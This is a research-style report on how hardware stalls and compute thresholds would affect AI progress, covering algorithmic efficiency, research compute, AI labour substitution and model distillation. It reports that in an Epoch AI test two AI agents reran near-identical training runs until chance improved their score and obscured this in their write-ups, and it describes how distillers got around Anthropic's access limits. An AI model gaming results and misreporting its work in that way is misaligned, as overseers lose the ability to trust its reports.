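Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but argues that it hardly affects the figures AI companies probably use. Comparing a modern model with an LSTM spans a decade in which training compute grew enormously. A company is more likely to compare this year's methods with last year's, and its training runs will have grown only a few-fold in that time.

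Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3×10²⁵), or about 3.3.

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would also have to train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5, so most of the year's progress would have happened even in a stall.

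In Davidson's example, the gain rises from 2.5 to 3.3 while compute triples, so it grows with about the 0.26th power of compute. The measured exponent for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the most important change of method on record, was about 0.39. Davidson is therefore already assuming methods about two-thirds as scale-dependent as that switch. With an exponent of 0.39, the gain at constant compute would be 2.2, or 1.8 if training runs had been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold before they stopped.

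So Davidson is probably right that one year's figure is not wildly inflated, provided companies measure progress the way the example assumes. But over six years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 1,400-fold, while a 2.5-fold yearly gain would cut it only about 240-fold.

### Recent progress without much larger runs

Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over about a year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods don't explain this well, because they need larger runs to deliver larger gains. Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier cause, though better data could also make the scaling curve steeper.

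In a post of 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly attributed a large part of the recent rise in AI capabilities to better algorithms. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays the post and adds that more efficient training lets models do better with the same compute or less.

This evidence counts against the strongest version of the scale-dependence argument, in which algorithms barely improve unless runs grow. It is weaker evidence about a hardware stall, because the companies' total compute was growing quickly throughout. They could run more experiments, generate more synthetic data and do more reinforcement learning even when their largest pretraining runs stayed the same size.

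### The measurement that would settle it

The most direct test, which is the second half of Davidson's calculation, is to train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute, then work out how much compute last year's methods would need to match it. The ratio of that amount to last year's compute is the efficiency gain. If the gain is close to the one measured at full size, scale dependence matters little over a year, but if it is close to 1, nearly all of the apparent progress came from the larger run.

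Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the curves are parallel or diverging. The comparison should cover post-training and performance on real tasks as well as pretraining loss. It should also count any compute used to generate training data with a larger model.

Companies may already have much of this information, since they routinely train small versions of a model before committing to a large run. Davidson wants them to publish it, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues that they should. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

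The result would matter a great deal for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep accelerating AI research on a fixed stock of compute. In the model from GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, such an explosion happens in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether it happens, more than all other factors combined.

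Even a clear result would cover only methods that researchers had already found. They found those methods while their compute for experiments was growing, and a hardware stall would restrict that compute too.

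## How much compute algorithmic research needs

Developers use experiment compute to find out which ideas work, and training compute to build the models they release. A hardware stall would limit both, but most compute rules count only training compute. If researchers can find better methods with a few chips, algorithms could keep improving through a stall, and regulators would see little of the work. Research that needs large clusters would slow during a stall and be easier for regulators to find.

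### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. They leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

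| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain.

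These figures are shares of spending, which differ from shares of FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%, and most of the compute would still have gone elsewhere.

With this split, a limit on final training runs would free very little compute for research. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and given the chips to its researchers, their compute would have risen by about 11%. A developer with the same split and a fixed stock of chips could instead make its final runs ten times as large by giving up all its experiments, but it would then stop finding better methods.

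OpenAI's spending has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reports a projected $9 billion for research and development compute in 2025 and puts the company's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that goes to experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things that AI companies should let the public track, and included a snapshot from inside Anthropic.

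### What past discoveries cost

Barnett, who later described how algorithmic progress could undo an international limit on training, has estimated how much compute individual discoveries took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* starts from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers explained their training in detail, and the earlier models they were based on. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations in these models and found the paper that introduced each one. Adding up the compute for all the training runs in a paper gave the cost of the innovation in FLOP. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, which can be a separate obstacle. Five of the innovations show the range:

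| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Chip speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9×10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the network | 4×10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Simpler normalisation step | 1.4×10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Faster attention software | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Splits training across many chips | negligible | 50 |

A single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat the Transformer paper's experiments in about 37 hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Many of these produce the same mathematical result more efficiently, so nobody has to train a model to check that they work. They may still need a lot of chips for a short time, as ZeRO did.

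Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 would have fit under two compute caps. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. The eight-chip cap is looser for researchers willing to wait, because in a year the chips could do about 8×10²² FLOP, dozens of times what GPT-2 took. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

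The estimates could be too low or too high. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and the large tests that show whether a method still works at scale often come later. OpenAI's spending suggests this hidden work is substantial. On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed. With fewer chips, they would probably have run smaller trials and abandoned the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's list also leaves out post-training and anything closed laboratories kept secret.

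Caps at these levels would exclude more of today's research than of past research. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the typical project would have about a thousand H100s. Part of this growth may simply be researchers using more compute because they have more chips.

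### Whether the cheap half matters most

Half of the innovations could account for most of the progress or very little of it. Barnett leaves measuring the gain from each innovation to future work, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough check. They credited the switch to the Transformer with 72% of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better division of compute between parameters and training text with another 16%.

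The Transformer would have fit well within either cap, but the work behind the other change would have exceeded both. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times as much as GPT-2. Smaller runs might have revealed the same mistake in the older advice, though with less certainty.

So the half that needed less compute includes the Transformer, the most valuable innovation of the period. But a laboratory limited to projects the size of GPT-2 would have got much less out of it, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The 2017 experiments showed that the design was good at translation, but they couldn't show that it would be hundreds of times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10²² FLOP. A laboratory under the cap could never have made a run that large.

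I would not lean heavily on one example, however important.

 The largest gains of 2025 and 2026 may have come from data and reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

### Substituting researchers for chips

A cap or a stall restricts compute but leaves developers free to hire. Its effect on research therefore depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, and often represent it with a production function such as

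*R* = [½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is the labour of researchers and *K* is experiment compute, all relative to their starting levels. The halves give labour and compute equal weight, which is an assumption made for simplicity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to *L*^½ × *K*^½, known as the Cobb–Douglas form. Different values of σ give very different results:

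| σ | Labour ×10, same compute | Labour ×100, same compute | Same labour, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.43 |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort. At a σ of 0.5, adding researchers can at most double that effort. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

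In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their approach relies on how laboratories respond to prices. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will choose

*K*/*L* ∝ (researcher's pay ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that responds by giving each researcher ten times as much compute has a σ of 1. If it gives each researcher a hundred times as much, σ is 2, and if it leaves compute per researcher unchanged, σ is 0.

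In their baseline version, Whitfill and Wu measure experiment compute in FLOP and estimate that σ is well above 1. In their alternative, they assume that experiments are informative only when they are close in size to a frontier training run, so they count how many experiments of that size a laboratory can run. This gives an estimate of σ close to zero. If the baseline estimate is right, adding researchers could make up for a stall in compute, but if the alternative is right, it would achieve almost nothing.

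The disagreement is mainly about whether results from small experiments hold in large training runs. Barnett's trend offers some evidence that they do. Compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year while frontier training compute grew fivefold, so published experiments have roughly halved in size each year relative to the largest runs. Developers still adopted the results, though they may have first run unpublished tests at much larger scale.

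### Whether AI researchers remove the limit

AI agents can add research labour much faster than laboratories can hire people. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code to serve models.

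Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean that models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the models themselves are improving faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

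Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must more than double to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it must speed up two- to threefold. In the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

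If these figures are right, they rule out the lower values of σ. If algorithms had been supplying 59% of the growth in effective compute, as they would with a tenfold yearly gain, algorithmic progress would have to run 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. That is above the table's ceiling of 2 for a σ of 0.5. Davidson (2026) makes the same point without the formula in *Updates from METR report*, noting that progress doubled when labour accelerated, even though compute growth did not. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, as labour continues to pull ahead.

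The conclusion is sensitive to METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. At 1.4, algorithmic progress would need to be only about 1.7 times as fast, and a σ of 0.5 would still be possible.

Experiment compute may also have accelerated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. His model makes software progress proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is labour and *K* is compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up in logarithms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. His argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and confirming it would require the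 company's actual figures.

Another explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from reinforcement learning, not from AI doing research, and that OpenAI had the same gain earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration.

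Outsiders can't easily tell how much compute algorithmic research needs, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to a hardware stall.

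In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

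### What agents can discover alone

METR studied people working with AI, while *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI working alone. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong post-training method as a baseline and asked them to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

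Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. Newer models that already knew of the human method still failed to match it, so models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as thinking of one.

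Lack of compute probably wasn't the main obstacle. If the chips were H100s running at 30% of their peak, each model had about 3×10²¹ FLOP, some 80 times the compute used in the Transformer paper. The agents lacked judgement about what to try and whether it had worked. More agents of the same quality might only have produced more false successes.

Agents do better when they have a clear score to improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This helps reconcile METR's results with Epoch AI's, because agents can speed up a laboratory considerably by doing its well-defined tasks while people choose the direction. Epoch AI's test covered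 only one discovery, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

None of these results comes from a laboratory with fixed compute. Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so even a real doubling would show only that AI labour is valuable when compute is also growing rapidly.

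### What a regulator could see

AI agents that do research need compute for inference as well as for their experiments. Inference takes fairly little. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses 5×10¹² FLOP/s. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak speed on this work, it can support about 20 agents. A cluster of 750 H100s, roughly the size at which the new US licensing rule applies, could support 15,000. Long documents and memory limits would reduce that number.

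Experiments at a realistic scale take far more compute. OpenRSI, a project that builds research tasks for AI agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run. One run would occupy all of the same 750 chips for just over a day, leaving none for the agents. On eight H100s, it would take more than three months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also predicts that experiments will use more compute than the AI researchers running them, with a leading laboratory devoting 35% of its compute to experiments and 5% to 10% to the researchers.

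How visible the research would be therefore depends on σ. If labour substitutes easily for compute, thousands of agents could make progress with small experiments on an unregistered cluster. Otherwise, they would need the large sites that governments can already find.

Finding the site isn't enough to identify the research, though, because agents working for a laboratory's researchers look much like agents working for its customers and can run on the same chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by moving all its inference chips to research. That would have required no new building or larger power supply, so satellite images would have shown no change. Watching the leading laboratories wouldn't cover all AI compute either, since Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute together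 probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

An inspector would need the operator's records of which jobs ran, for whom and on how many chips. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, so they can monitor measures such as compute allocation. This access would reveal a shift at Anthropic from serving customers to research, but only because the company had agreed to it.

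## Distillation: copying capability from a larger model

A developer that lacks the chips to discover a capability may still be able to copy it through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation matters for compute rules because training the student can take far less compute than training the teacher did, and a threshold normally applies to each model separately.

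### What the student learns from

The fullest form of distillation uses the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token actually came next. In distillation, the student learns the teacher's whole set of probabilities by minimising

loss = −τ² × Σ *P*(*a*) log *Q*(*a*)

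The sum runs over every possible next token *a*, *P* is the teacher's probability for that token, and *Q* is the student's. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a training sentence reads "She plays the violin". Ordinary training pushes the model towards predicting "violin" after "She plays the". A larger teacher model might assign probabilities of 30% to "piano", 25% to "guitar", 10% to "violin" and almost nothing to "treaty", so the student can learn from one sentence what it would otherwise need many to learn.

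This method needs either the teacher's weights or an interface that reports probabilities, and commercial interfaces mostly return text. Training on the teacher's written answers is simpler but loses the information about alternatives. Reasoning traces, the steps a reasoning model writes out before answering, are more valuable because they show the student how to reach an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic limit what users can see of their models' traces. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek got around this limit by asking its model Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

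Synthetic data is a broader category than distillation and covers any training text that a program or model wrote. For example, a model might write solutions to mathematics problems and train on the ones a checker accepts, without copying a stronger model. Distillation also differs from stealing weights. A thief who breaks into a developer's computers gets the finished model and doesn't have to train anything. A distiller needs only the teacher's answers, but ends up with an imperfect copy.

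### Measured savings

The standard early example is DistilBERT, from 2019, whose teacher was BERT, a Google model for analysing text. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Imitation accounts for only part of the saving, because DistilBERT's developers also started it from some of BERT's own layers.

Distilled reasoning models made the method much more prominent in 2025. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 answers, most of them with R1's reasoning. Weeks later, in *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, from May 2025, compares distillation directly with reinforcement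 learning on the same small model. Alibaba has the student model generate its own answers and uses the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token.

All three reports give scores on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition for American high-school students:

| Model | Parameters | Last stage of training | Compute for that stage | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion per token | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | – | 79.8% |
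| R1 student | 32 billion | Distillation | about 1.6×10²¹ FLOP | 72.6% |
| R1 student | 7 billion | Distillation | about 3×10²⁰ FLOP | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek's comparison model | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | – | 47.0% |
| s1 | 32 billion | Distillation | 7 H100-hours | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | Reinforcement learning | 17,920 GPU-hours | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | Distillation | 1,800 GPU-hours | 74.4% |

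The FLOP figures for R1's students are rough. They assume that R1's answers averaged 5,000 tokens and that each student trained on them twice. Both direct comparisons favour distillation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did much better by copying R1 than by practising on its own. Alibaba's model also did better with distillation, which took a tenth of the GPU-hours.

These savings apply only to the last stage of training. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student began as Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the pretraining of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Copying R1's reasoning added less than a thousandth to the student's total training compute. Someone who could download Qwen2.5 therefore needed little compute to make the student, but this didn't show that a developer could get the same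 ability with little compute overall.

### When distilling beats training from scratch

For pretraining, the most systematic evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They distilled models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens, and compared the students with models of the same size that had learned directly from text. Slightly simplified, they count the compute as

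total = 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

*N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens, with *s* for the student and *t* for the teacher. The first term is the compute needed to train the student, the second is the compute needed to run the teacher over the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute needed to train the teacher. When the teacher is three times as large as the student, running it takes as much compute as training the student.

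If the teacher model already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does, up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up. If a developer must train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is always the better choice. Training a teacher can be worthwhile if the developer will distil many students from it or also sell access to it.

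A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss mattered, not its size as such, and that beyond a certain point a stronger teacher made the student worse, which they call the capacity gap. The teacher's probabilities become increasingly hard for the student to match, and the student stops benefiting from the teacher's improvement. A developer with very little compute therefore can't simply copy the world's best model into a tiny one.

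These experiments used English web text and measured pretraining loss, so they don't directly cover reasoning traces. But the basic condition still applies. Distillation appears to need little compute in the AIME comparisons because the teacher had already been trained, either by someone else or under a separate budget.

### What a compute threshold would count

Take a teacher with 300 billion parameters that learned from 56 trillion tokens, which makes about 10²⁶ FLOP. An 8-billion-parameter student trains on 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 10²³ FLOP, and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every one of them. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. Where the student stands depends entirely on what the regulator counts:

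| What the regulator counts | FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 10²³ | a hundredth |
| The above, plus running the teacher | 1.4×10²⁴ | about a seventh |
| The above, plus 1% of the teacher's training | 2.4×10²⁴ | about a quarter |
| The above, plus all of the teacher's training | 10²⁶ | ten times as much |

The figure in the second row would be much smaller if the student learned from written answers instead. Generating 10 billion tokens of answers with this teacher takes 6×10²¹ FLOP, which is 6% of the compute used to train the student.

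None of these methods is obviously right. Counting all of the teacher's compute would put every student above the threshold, including those too weak to do harm. Splitting it among a hundred students, as in the third row, leaves all of them below the threshold, and each student's share would change whenever someone distilled another. A developer that uses a rival's model through an interface also usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used to train it. Some legal rules count part of this compute, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data. But Ansari documented a lack of independent checks on reported compute, and the same gap applies to whether developers have used distillation to get around a threshold.

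The threshold does cover the teacher. If the teacher's developer was in the same jurisdiction, it would have had to assess and reduce the risks before any student existed. But those precautions may not carry over to the student. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects that distilled models have reached the public without safeguards proportionate to their abilities.

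Dollar figures have the same accounting problem. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The data itself was probably cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. If V3 did depend on American models, the large omitted cost is what developers spent training those models.

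The advisory is also weak evidence about V3. It lists twelve American models as distilled by DeepSeek for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek might have used those for later updates, but not for the V3 of December 2024, the version the $5.6 million figure refers to.

### The disputes of 2026

The allegations began in February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

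OpenAI made a similar complaint to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, alleging that people at DeepSeek had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs for training (Huxiu, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*, 2026). Google shares the two companies' view that distillation lets rivals copy frontier capabilities faster and more cheaply (杨, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, 2026).

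By September the numbers were much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The security agencies' advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies from February, and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

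China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote the ministry's description of distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. They add that American companies have distilled Chinese models and that the advisory offered no evidence. Anthropic, which had agreed the year before to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, also drew some mockery in the United States for its original complaint. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), in Fortune, quoted the response "How the turn tables" in its headline.

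Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, it campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. But Anthropic isn't the only source. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and finds Chinese developers using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. It seems well established that some of them distil American models, but it is less clear how much this has helped them.

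A rough calculation suggests that "core" is too strong a word for pretraining. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's February total comes to about 32 billion tokens and Alibaba's to about 300 billion. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The accused companies still had to build large base models on their own chips. The word may be fair for post-training, since *s1* nearly doubled its starting model's AIME score with a thousand examples. Distillation also can't explain all of the fall in training compute described in earlier sections. Epoch AI points out that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress.

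Anthropic uses the allegations to defend export controls. It argues that observers have mistaken copied capability for proof that Chinese companies can overcome a chip shortage through innovation, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips anyway. The first point is reasonable and gives another reason for caution about crediting chip scarcity for DeepSeek's efficiency. The second applies mainly to training the base model and to any later reinforcement learning. Training a model the size of V4-Pro on 32 billion harvested tokens would take about 10²² FLOP, or a thousandth of its pretraining compute.

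### Detection and government action

Companies look for distillation in patterns of use, because any single request may be innocent. The signs are large volumes of similar requests that target a narrow set of skills and come from many accounts that behave alike. Anthropic reported in October that, on early evidence, new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. 杨 explains that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

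Such monitoring protects only models that their developers keep behind an interface. Anyone can download an open-weight teacher, read its full output probabilities and distil it in private. As open models improve, a distiller loses less when the American companies block its access.

Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters. American law covers parts of it, but Huxiu reports that prosecutors can rarely use the main computer-fraud statute against people overseas, and that a trade-secrets case would require proof that particular outputs produced a rival's capability. A White House memorandum, NSTM-4, classifies foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. By late July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without opposition, according to SUN Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026). The bill was not yet law in mid-November,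 when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

Critics of the bill say it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at will. They would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require public evidence before the government names an offender. A second, bipartisan bill would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The government could also put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but as of mid-October it had not done so over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

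### If the teachers stop improving

Distillation spreads existing capability, but nobody has shown that it can advance the frontier by itself. R1's students all scored below R1, and Busbridge and colleagues built their scaling law so that even a student of unlimited size with unlimited data only matches its teacher's loss. They did find some students that beat their teachers. This helps a developer whose student is the stronger learner, but such a student could do at least as well through ordinary training with enough compute.

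Frontier developers use their current models to write training data for the next ones, so distillation can contribute to an advance. But the new ability has to come from something else, such as a larger training run or reinforcement learning against a checker.

A follower that reproduces each frontier model six months after its release would slow to half its pace if the frontier did. If the frontier stopped, the follower would catch up six months later and have nothing left to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *How to pace the US frontier* when they argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, by leaving them less capable models to distil.

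Existing capabilities could still get cheaper. Developers would have time to distil the best model into smaller ones, within the limits of the capacity gap, and to pass its capabilities on to developers who could never have trained it. A stall would therefore give a regulator little protection against a dangerous ability that today's largest models already have. Distillation offers no way around the stall for abilities that no model has yet.

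Z.ai's experience is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer loses access to the models it distils from. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. If that is right, losing access pushed Z.ai back towards its own algorithms, though the comparison is Z.ai's own and work on the design may have begun before the safeguards took effect.

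## Inference and reinforcement learning: capability added after pretraining

A developer with no stronger model to copy can still get more capability from its own. It can use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, or have the finished model use more compute on each question. Both methods add capability after pretraining, so a rule that counts only pretraining compute doesn't account for them. But both use a lot of compute, so a hardware stall would limit them too.

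### Learning to reason by trial and error

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often thousands of tokens long, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work, and its reasoning gets longer.

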